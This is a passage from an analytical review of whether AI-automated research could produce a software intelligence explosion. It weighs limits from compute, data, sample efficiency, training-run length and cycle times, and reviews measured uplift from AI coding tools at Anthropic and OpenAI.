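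They then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. With the slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth has slowed. If the shrinking benefit for the largest models is real, the delays grow, from two years to seven for week-long tasks. The delays are more informative than the dates, which depend on a trend that ended in 2025 and on one company's plans.

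METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and companies partly compensating by investing more in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues' main model allows little of this compensation, because it assumes that only compute improves algorithms. When they add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

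Automated researchers could change the result much more. If labour can replace experiments, algorithms might keep improving after compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume this won't happen, so their forecast holds only until a software explosion begins and can't be used as evidence against one.

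## Checking the assumption about data

Eth and Davidson's premises cover chips and training time but not data. A laboratory cut off from the world could keep rewriting its training code, but its models would still need data to learn from. In a software explosion, automated researchers would have to find that data in what the laboratory already has, or create it.

### What data do in training

A model acquires language, facts and a rough grasp of many skills from pretraining text, most of which comes from the web. It then learns from demonstrations how experts do particular tasks. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

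In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The task might be solving a maths problem with a known answer, or writing software that has to pass certain tests. Developers package the task, the tools and the scoring program as an "environment". Nobody has to demonstrate a solution, so the model can become better at the task than the people who set it.

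All these sources of data are hard to expand. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) points out that computing power grows much faster than the supply of web text. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that the benefit falls off quickly after about four passes. Experts' time is expensive, and someone has to build each environment.

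A software intelligence explosion requires AI to keep becoming more capable without waiting for new data from the world. A laboratory might need more text like the text it has (quantity), better examples of skills its data already covers (quality), or examples of a skill its data doesn't cover at all, such as operating factory machines (coverage). Forethought uses these categories because fixing one shortage may not help with another.

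### How much past progress came from data

Because estimates of algorithmic efficiency also include gains from better data, Epoch AI calls the phrase "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge went further. He compared two open models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. Qwen3 performs vastly better, and he attributes this almost entirely to data because he considers the models' designs and training methods practically identical. Qwen3's developers trained it on huge amounts of machine-written maths, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills people test, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Millidge admits that his claim is "theoretically just vibes" and that he offers no detailed evidence for it.

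He did propose a test in which old and new designs are trained on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small version of this test. The researchers combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

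The split is less clear than those two numbers suggest. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold improvement over six years, but the combined gain was only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold, so the two must overlap. If both were measured from the 2019 starting point, upgrading the data first leaves only a 1.25-fold gain for the models. Upgrading the models first leaves a fourfold gain for the data, barely more than the models' 3.7-fold gain. Data contribute more in either order, but the margin could be large or tiny.

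The experiment also used very small training runs, which understate the benefit of model designs that help more at larger scale. The researchers note that small models may also benefit more from clean data than large ones do. The earlier comparison of LSTMs and transformers allowed for a much smaller contribution from data, perhaps because it measured how well models predict text rather than how well they answer questions.

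If data account for much of the progress, estimates of r, the returns to research, depend on data continuing to improve. Ho and Whitfill calculated an r of 0.96 from OpenAI's growth. If data accounted for two-thirds of the doublings in efficiency and then stopped improving, while everything else continued as before, r would fall to 0.32.

They wouldn't necessarily stop. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that much of this work consists of filtering text in different ways and testing which version trains a better model, which automated researchers could do. But most of the collections in the study were selected from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how much selection can help. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the data used after pretraining, because developers are only beginning to learn how to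 build good environments and AI could help.

Nathan Lambert, who works on language-model training, doubts that data research is easy to automate. His *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects, responds to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. He describes researchers exploring data, building intuitions and launching big training runs on a hunch. In one of his own projects, a small set of machine-written instructions unexpectedly improved a model's maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that step-by-step optimisation would not have reached. However, a laboratory with far more researchers would presumably make more such finds if it had the chips to test them.

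Lambert also warns against reading too much into benchmark scores. Laboratories pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that look almost identical to the questions in popular benchmarks, so a steep rise in scores may show only that developers worked on that kind of question. This is still a good reason for caution, though some of his other evidence is out of date. He doubted that training on coding problems would lead to discoveries, but Cunningham and colleagues now report that AI agents have beaten the best previous results on some optimisation problems.

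### Skills that need practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, accepts for the sake of argument that AI will automate AI research. But he denies that AI with superhuman ability in every field would soon follow. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Automated researchers confined to a data centre could raise their models' test scores without making the models better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

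Reed argues that AI gets good at whatever it can practise, and that for most work there is nothing to practise on. The web contains plenty of writing about how to run a company or negotiate a deal, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing these things. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the web contains the work itself.

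Learning more efficiently doesn't help if there is no data to learn from. Reed thinks simulation doesn't help much either, because researchers who have never seen a job done can't tell whether their simulation of it is right. Some information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until people act, so a simulator couldn't supply it however intelligent it was.

He has some evidence that scores can mislead even in programming. According to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software repairs.

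Reed warns readers that his claims are "bombastic", and his claim that the data don't exist is too strong. Companies hold emails, spreadsheets and records of past decisions and their results. Those records are private, but it might be possible to buy access to them. His point about customers is harder to answer. But even if he is right about everything in his essay, AI research could still accelerate.

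He challenges that possibility too in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He says AI research involves many skills that people learn through experience, including designing experiments, running enormous computing clusters, producing chips and judging which ideas are worth trying (often called research taste). Much of this knowledge has never been written down. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, gathering enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Such delays could add several years.

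The chipmaking example doesn't apply to a software explosion, which by definition uses existing chips. For the other skills, an AI laboratory is unusually well placed to collect data because the work happens on its own premises. It can record its staff, keep the results of every experiment and see where its automated researchers go wrong. AI also shows signs of acquiring some research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which an April 2026 model beat human researchers at choosing what to do next 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison covers only some of the decisions a researcher makes.

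Forethought concedes in its report that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Examples of good research taste are much scarcer than examples of code, and skills learned in one environment still seem to carry over poorly to others. Forethought is more confident about what happens after AI has matched human researchers.

### Learning from fewer examples

Forethought accepts that today's training methods would need a vast number of examples of every job. It argues that automated researchers would first invent a method that matches or exceeds human sample efficiency, meaning that it needs no more examples than a person does to learn a skill. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each one to learn from.

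Language models are still far less efficient than people at learning from data. Forethought estimates that current models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. This ratio somewhat overstates the gap in efficiency, since a model also learns far more facts than any person knows.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* shows that simple methods can narrow it. The researchers fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and asked how well a model could do with unlimited compute. They trained larger models repeatedly on the same text, used stronger safeguards against memorising it, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. The result matched their baseline with 5.17 times as much text. On maths data, a similar approach was 17.5 times as data-efficient as ordinary further training.

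Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about seven successive 5.17-fold gains. More importantly, the researchers achieved this gain by using more compute, which a software explosion cannot increase. They could compress the combined models into a single model one-eighth the size and keep 83% of the benefit of combining them, but this still requires training the original models first. So the experiment is good evidence that models can learn from less data, but much weaker evidence that they can do so on a fixed stock of chips.

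Forethought also argues that a software explosion needs no growing supply of data, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. But the usual measure of software progress counts only compute, so a new method that halves the compute counts as progress even if it needs as much text as before. Forethought acknowledges that it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved. Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument that most algorithmic progress has in effect let models learn more from the same data. If so, Forethought would be right, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Forethought's argument is stronger for experiments, because researchers can use the same data in each one.

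A method invented inside a data centre might also work outside it. Forethought distinguishes the trained model, which often does badly in a new field, from the method that trained it. A neural network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, mastered both games. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. Human brains can learn algebra, though they evolved long before it existed.

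The first two examples show only that a method can move to a field with plenty of data or feedback, and the jobs in dispute have little of either. Chess and Go have exact rules, so a computer can play and score any number of games. Transformers learned to handle images from huge collections of images. The human example is more relevant, because people learn new trades from a modest amount of experience.

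Forethought suggests developing methods on coding and maths, then testing them on very different digital tasks, such as specialised accounting software or computer games, and finally on a few real jobs. This would partly answer Reed, who doubts that isolated researchers could tell a good general learner from a bad one. Researchers could also try it on a small scale before anyone automates AI research.

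A bigger problem is that if the explosion is supposed to produce the efficient learner, it has to start without one. A reader of Forethought's report objected that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, which may require roughly human sample efficiency. Forethought answers a similar objection by saying that people would keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce, and that without people, AI would get through those parts with constant checking and long deliberation. That may be enough for AI to match human researchers. It is less convincing once research moves too fast for people to follow, because AI would then have to form its own judgement about ideas that were only weeks old.

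### Making data that people can't supply

So far, developers have improved their data mainly by using what people already know. They select good text, pay experts for demonstrations and build environments from existing software. Forethought expects these sources to run out once AI is better than the best human experts, because nobody can then demonstrate what the next model needs to learn.

AI would have to create its own training data. It could work on a problem for a long time, reach a better answer than usual, and train the next model to reach that answer quickly. It could also set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Transformer reports that this already works fairly well in maths and coding, where a developer can generate many solutions and keep only the correct ones. Forethought agrees that this kind of data is harder to make than data people can supply.

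AI's own discoveries could also make its training material obsolete. A model understands the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, there may be only a few reports on it, and a model that needs many examples will understand the new method less well than the old one. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". Research could therefore speed up for a while and then falter.

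AI could write the missing tutorials, but machine-written text doesn't always help. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that adding paraphrases of existing text helped small models, with up to about 600 million weights, but not models with 7 billion or more. Paraphrases add no information, so this isn't evidence against other kinds of synthetic data. A laboratory could add information by running its new method in many settings and recording the results, but this would use chips that the laboratory needs for other experiments.

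Forethought accepts that both problems would slow an explosion, though it would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. It argues that progress would still accelerate. For example, AI might otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data made each stage 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second one and a half. The second stage would still take only a quarter as long as the first.

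This works if the handicap stays at 50%. In the September paper's calculation, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the handicap made the first doubling take 50% longer and the second 100% longer, the second would take about as long as the first, since 0.76 × 2/1.5 is just over 1. Data could become steadily harder to make if each model needed more computing power than the last to improve on its own answers, or if those answers became harder to check. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this difficulty grows.

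Historical estimates of r could also be too low for an explosion. Forethought points out that developers may already be finding improvements harder as their data approach the best human work. If so, the estimates include a growing difficulty that would disappear once AI makes its own data. Forethought thinks this is less likely, because extracting knowledge from people and creating it from scratch seem to be different activities.

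### Buying data

Money can solve some of these problems. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, still well below the tens of billions they spend on compute. They also produce data themselves, which by some guesses uses about 20% of their compute. Mercor, a company that supplies expert workers, had annualised revenue of roughly $2 billion by mid-2026, though Forethought cautions that such figures include customers and work unrelated to frontier AI. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what the laboratories themselves spend.

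Forethought researcher Tom Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for several leading laboratories, was less confident about the speed. His company needs experts at attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. He warned that anyone who tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop". A bigger budget can attract such people from other work, but training new ones takes time. AI could eventually do this job too, if it first learned the skill from existing experts.

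A company may also refuse to share private records that give it an advantage, especially if its competitors could then use an AI trained on them. Forethought replies that an AI company could offer the business more money than it ever expects to earn, or train a model that only that business may use.

A deal to sell data can fail even when it would raise total profit. In Forethought's example, companies that supply bread, butter and cheese to the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, and the third company can demand $4 because it holds the missing data. That leaves the two sellers with $1 between them, less than the $2 they made before. A deal in which everyone sells is unstable too, because at least one company would get no more than $3 and could do better by holding out.

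Exclusive models avoid some of this bargaining, but they learn more slowly because companies don't pool their records. Forethought also mentions distrust of AI companies, resistance from employees and legal restrictions as obstacles. It guesses that AI would still learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion, because a company that held out would lose to rivals that didn't. That guess depends on human-level sample efficiency and on companies' willingness to sell.

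### Narrow and broad capabilities

The data problem is much worse for some skills than for others. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, meaning skill at improving algorithms, from broad capability, which determines how much AI contributes to the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. The condition for acceleration in algorithmic efficiency is still s + uvw > 1, but v and w now refer to narrow capability. AI could therefore meet this condition without getting better at most jobs.

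The condition for broad capability includes one more term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "superelasticity". It is the percentage change in broad capability's response to better algorithms when efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose that s + uvw is 1.2, so algorithms are accelerating, but each 1% rise in efficiency reduces this response by 0.3%. The total is then 0.9, which is below 1. By the time efficiency has risen a hundredfold, it is growing 2.5 times as fast as at the start. But the response has shrunk to a quarter of its original size, so broad capability is improving at only 63% of its original pace.

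The response might shrink in this way if better algorithms were enough to surpass people at optimising code but other work needed data that laboratories didn't have. But Cunningham and colleagues expect mathematics and other easily checked work to benefit alongside AI research. They also suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples while in use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Still, they consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term.

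The table shows how long an AI would take to learn to tune a piece of code or manage a shop, depending on how many scored attempts it needs. The figures are for a hypothetical laboratory that can run 1,000 attempts at a time. Each version of the code takes ten minutes to run and score, while a shop's annual profit takes a year to find out.

| Attempts needed | Tuning code | Managing a shop |
|---|---|---|
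| 10,000 | 100 minutes | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 1 year |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 1 year |

The first tenfold improvement in sample efficiency shortens the shopkeeping by nine years. A second tenfold improvement reduces the number of shops the laboratory needs from 1,000 to 100 but saves no more time.

An AI could avoid the wait by studying old accounts or watching experienced managers. Four months of recordings would show how those managers work, and might be enough for the AI to match them, but would not show which of their decisions had turned out well by the end of the year. To surpass them sooner, the laboratory would need a quicker measure of success, such as weekly sales, but an AI trained to raise weekly sales might cut every price below cost.

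## Checking the assumption about speed

Even with enough chips and data, AI researchers would have to wait for each improvement to take effect before they could build on it. Vinge expected intelligent machines to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". This assumption is hard to check because people use "speed" to mean how fast one AI thinks, how many copies of it run at once, or how long each round of improvement takes. A laboratory might have millions of very fast AI researchers and still need three months to train the model that replaces them.

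### Thinking speed, copies and cycle time

The takeoff forecast that accompanies *AI 2027* estimates that a laboratory with superhuman AI researchers could use a fifth of its compute to run 200,000 copies of them, each thinking 40 times as fast as a person. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the equivalent of 8 million human workers.

Running more copies of an AI is equivalent to running it faster only for work that the copies can divide among themselves. Suppose a line of reasoning takes a person 40 days because every step depends on the one before. An AI that thinks 40 times as fast finishes it in a day, but 8 million AIs that think at human speed still need 40 days. Extra copies help more with checking a million experiment logs, which they can read at the same time.

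*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in software efficiency to population growth among automated researchers, since more efficient software lets the same chips supply more labour. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday, according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. That figure is closer to a count of copies, and it doesn't show how much the agents got done in a day or how soon a better model would replace them.

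The generation time is the time between one improvement and the next one that builds on it. Faster thinking shortens only the part of that time spent on thinking.

### Doublings that take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months

Chalmers described a speed explosion in which successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on. The idea goes back to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which modelled what would happen once AI worked on improving computers. Ord's simplified version of that model, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the same series. In the model, the AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings occur by year 4.

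The researchers wouldn't notice any acceleration, because every doubling takes two years of their own thinking time. In calendar time, the 11th doubling takes 17 hours and the 21st takes one minute.

Solomonoff's own model is less tidy. In it, cheaper computing buys more AI researchers instead of faster ones:

dc/dt = R × x

growth rate of x = 0.173 × c

Here c is the size of the research community, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on AI researchers. Both c and x start at 1. Computing power per dollar would double every four years if the community stayed at its original size, or every two years if it were twice as large.

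With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the entire community of human computer scientists. The model then reaches infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, so cutting the budget a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold. Solomonoff worked through the 11-year case. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

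The roboticist Hans Moravec later asked how much faster each generation of machines has to be. The table shows how many years different numbers of generations would take if the first takes two years and each later one takes proportionally less time as the machines get faster.

| Speed of generation n, compared with the first | 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations | Infinitely many |
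|---|---|---|---|---|
| n times as fast | 5.9 | 10.4 | 15.0 | never |
| n² times as fast | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Twice as fast as the generation before | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Speed therefore doesn't have to grow exponentially for the model to have a singularity. According to Ord, Moravec found that the threshold for a singularity is only slightly above n times as fast, at roughly n × log n × log log n and so on.

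Both men's models assume that turning a better design into working chips involves no fixed delay. By the 21st doubling in the simplified version, a factory has one minute to make and install the new chips. If six months of the original two years were manufacturing time that never shrinks, the doublings would take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, approaching six months. By year 4 the model would have completed two doublings instead of infinitely many.

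The simplified version also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, but chip research has needed more and more people to keep up its pace. Solomonoff called the continued fall in computing costs critical to his equations, and admitted that for technologies not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

### Why bigger gains can't replace shorter cycles

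Feedback often happens in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes it well enough. The steps in AI research can last months or years. Ord therefore replaces the usual differential equation with a series of cycles, and proves that a quantity has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

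- the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time;
- the gains from all the cycles add up without limit.

The conditions are independent, so easily meeting one can't make up for failing the other. If every cycle takes at least a week, for example, at most 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after a year is finite, however large the individual gains are. The same is true for any other minimum cycle length and any other date.

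Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. Suppose the cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 months and so on, and each one multiplies capability A by 2ᴬ. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits, all in about two months. There is no singularity, because the cycle lengths have no finite sum. Now suppose that cycle n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 months, and that the cycles add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A. After four cycles A has reached only about 3.1, but there is a singularity roughly eight years after the start. If we rule out a singularity, we therefore still know very little about how much AI might improve.

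Ord's result also holds when progress is continuous. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, capability grows continuously, but each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI researchers. Any such delay prevents a singularity. If r, the returns to research, is above 1, growth is still super-exponential, and the number of doublings achieved eventually rises by a factor of about r in each delay period. With r at 1.39, from the September paper's estimates, and a delay of three months, that number would rise about 3.7-fold a year.

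Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the September paper's calculation, every doubling of software quality from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. The calculation doesn't include time for training runs. If a new model still needs a three-month run, the laboratory can keep to that schedule only if each run produces several doublings or it finds ways to improve a model it has already trained.

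### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a minimum, he finds it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The cycles stop getting shorter. Growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster machine pace.
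4. Improvements run out and capability levels off.

For example, suppose efficiency doubles once per cycle and the first cycle takes six months. Each later cycle is 10% shorter than the last, until cycles reach a minimum of two months. The super-exponential phase lasts about three and a half years, during which efficiency doubles 11 times. After that, efficiency rises 64-fold a year, compared with fourfold at the original pace. The model would have a singularity at year 5 if there were no minimum. Instead, efficiency has risen about a millionfold by then, compared with a thousandfold if the cycles had stayed at six months.

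The third phase requires each cycle to improve AI by a constant percentage. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. Ord also points out that the plateau needn't be near the limits of intelligence. Progress could stop much earlier because of the type of chip, the limits of neural networks, missing data or some weakness in the AI that began the process.

### The part of the cycle that stays slow

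Suppose a cycle takes six months, with four spent on thinking, coding and analysis and two on a training run that can't be shortened. However much faster the thinking gets, the cycle will still take at least two months.

| Thinking speed | Length of cycle | Cycles are faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 6 months | 1× |
| 2× | 4 months | 1.5× |
| 10× | 2.4 months | 2.5× |
| 40× | 2.1 months | 2.9× |
| Unlimited | 2 months | 3× |

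This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component can speed up a whole machine. If a share u of the time can't be shortened and the rest goes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(u + (1 − u)/s). It can never exceed 1/u, which is three here because u is a third.

The published durations for steps in the feedback loop vary enormously, and some are only rough descriptions.

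| Step | Time it takes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the software that lets a model use tools | Seconds | Ord |
| Training a leading model | 3 months or more | Chan and colleagues |
| Building hardware and the facilities for it | Years | Chan and colleagues |
| Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method | Decades | Ord |

Long experiments belong in the table too, but companies publish little about how long theirs take. Real-world tests have no typical length. An AI might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to manufacture it and give it to each patient. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much training runs and experiments delay progress. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

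The shortest loop in the table can't replace the others. An AI that repeatedly redesigned its own tools might improve somewhat, but Ord doubts it would get very far if the model itself never changed.

Amdahl's law can also make the delay look worse than it is, because it limits the number of cycles but not the progress made in each. At 40 times human speed, each researcher can do 80 months of thinking during a two-month training run. Some of that thinking could go into improving the next model, although the researchers would have to do it without the improvements the model in training will bring. Stages can also overlap, with work on one model continuing while another is in training.

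### Making training runs shorter

The two-month figure in the example may not be fixed either. Eth and Davidson argue that a laboratory could use some of its gains in training efficiency to finish sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could cut each run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Companies would have a strong reason to do this during an explosion, since a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

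In one example, the first training run takes two months. If each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, the limit is eight months. These limits hold only if the percentage reduction continues, with enough efficiency left over to keep improving the models. Runs of 2, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25 months also get shorter each time, but they could continue forever without falling below one month, so their total length would have no limit.

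Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, estimates how much progress is delayed when a laboratory uses software gains to shorten training runs as well as to improve its models. Davidson thinks that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the length of a training run as well takes one more doubling, which saves time instead of improving the model. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20%.

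The extra doubling matters more if the acceleration would otherwise be sharp. In the September paper's calculation, the pace doubles after about 2.5 doublings. Adding one more increases the time to tenfold progress from 17 months to about 23.

Davidson's note also contains a simulation in which retraining causes a much longer delay. The simulation begins when AI first automates all AI research, with algorithms already doubling in efficiency every month and training runs still taking 100 days. In one version, software goes to infinity in 5 months without retraining and in 16 months with it. If training runs have already fallen to 30 days by the start, it takes 10 months with retraining. The delay is therefore longest if full automation arrives suddenly, before laboratories have a reason to shorten their training runs.

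Even these figures may be optimistic. Despite the note's title, the simulation lets one model keep learning instead of training each new model from scratch, and it sets no minimum training time. Training also proceeds in steps, each starting from the weights the last one produced. To shorten a run beyond a certain point, a lab has to spread the work of each step over its chips more effectively. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if labs can't do this.

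Training runs could still become much shorter before they reached such a limit. Cutting a run from three months to three days takes a 30-fold gain in efficiency, or about five doublings. The time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2 has already fallen by much more than a factor of 30. Laboratories could also avoid some full training runs by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, as Chan and colleagues suggest, though they say it is unclear how far this can go. Post-training changes the model itself, so it may achieve more than redesigning the software around it. The evidence for a long delay is stronger than the evidence for a permanent barrier.

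### Fast progress without an explosion

In its takeoff forecast, *AI 2027* predicts that its superhuman researchers will make AI research about 25 times as fast. That is a small effect for the equivalent of 8 million workers, so the forecast allows for large diminishing returns. The figure is still demanding, because for a six-month cycle to become 25 times as fast, everything that is hard to shorten must fit into about a week. In the Amdahl example, thinking 40 times as fast makes the cycles only 2.9 times as fast, so each cycle would have to bring nearly nine times as many doublings as before to make research 25 times as fast.

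In Interconnects, Lambert calls it very unlikely that progress will go from twice its normal speed to 100 times within a few years, as the scenario claims. He points out that the 100-fold figure includes the time needed to train the models, so a six-month cycle would take less than two days. His doubts are reasonable for a laboratory that still depends on long training runs, but they are weaker against a speed-up of three or five times.

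A much weaker process could still produce years of progress in a single year. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software at first doubles every three days, but r is 0.9, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Because progress keeps slowing, they don't count this as an intelligence explosion. They calculate that AI capacity would still double about 30 times in the first year. When they wrote, it was doubling about six times a year, including growth in hardware. One year would therefore bring about five years of progress at the old rate.

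Davidson and Houlden guess that a true software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time.

Ord makes the point without assuming that progress keeps accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a company that now triples its algorithmic efficiency every year would raise it about 59,000-fold in a year. Everyone else would have that year to adjust to a decade's worth of progress at today's pace.

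## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Every model of the feedback loop needs a number for how strongly AI capability drives the search for better algorithms, and METR calls this the most uncertain relationship in the loop. AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, so the effect so far can at least be measured. The usual measure is uplift, the factor by which AI raises its users' output. Published estimates run from slightly below 1, which means AI slowed people down, to about 4. They differ partly because the models have improved and partly because they count different things. Figures from inside the companies also depend on what CSET calls "patchy, voluntary releases".

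### Code and computing power

Measures of activity, such as the share of code written by AI, are the easiest to collect but the weakest evidence of a speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, explains how the company calculated its figure of more than 80% for code written by AI. The figure is the share of lines accepted into the company's main codebase in May that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure may be slightly low, because the tracking has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

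However, the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If she now writes 20 and Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% and the total hasn't changed. If she still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, the share is again 80%, but the total is five times as large.

Anthropic also counts the lines of code merged per engineer. That number stayed level from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would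 have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would probably never have given anyone that job, so the four years aren't a measure of labor saved.

Line counts can also miss valuable work. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the problem to one obscure setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. Finding the setting helped the company a lot but probably added almost nothing to the line count.

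OpenAI has published figures on computing power instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of research compute that runs AI for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, while the number of tokens used by the company's AI agents rose about 22-fold. The starting share can't have been above 1%, because the final share can't exceed 100%. If it started at 0.01%, it rose to only 1%, and the other 99% of research compute was still used for other work.

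These measures track what goes into research. They would rise even if the agents wasted most of their tokens, and they would not show any gain from agents doing more with the same number of tokens. OpenAI notes that they "do not measure research progress on their own".

### What researchers say about themselves

Surveys that try to measure output rely on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI. METR (2026), a May report on a survey of 349 technical workers, separates the speed of their work from its value. The median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question.

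An example shows how this gap can arise. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so she has worked 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters to her research, and she built it only because AI made it quick, the value of her week's work has barely changed.

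The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. These are recollections and forecasts given in one sitting, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

METR also doubts the size of the reported gains. It looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier research in which people overestimated the effect of AI. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. However, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which would be odd if the tools were nearly useless.

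The higher figure comes from Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic reported the result in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies its release. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely an overestimate, and Anthropic expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower".

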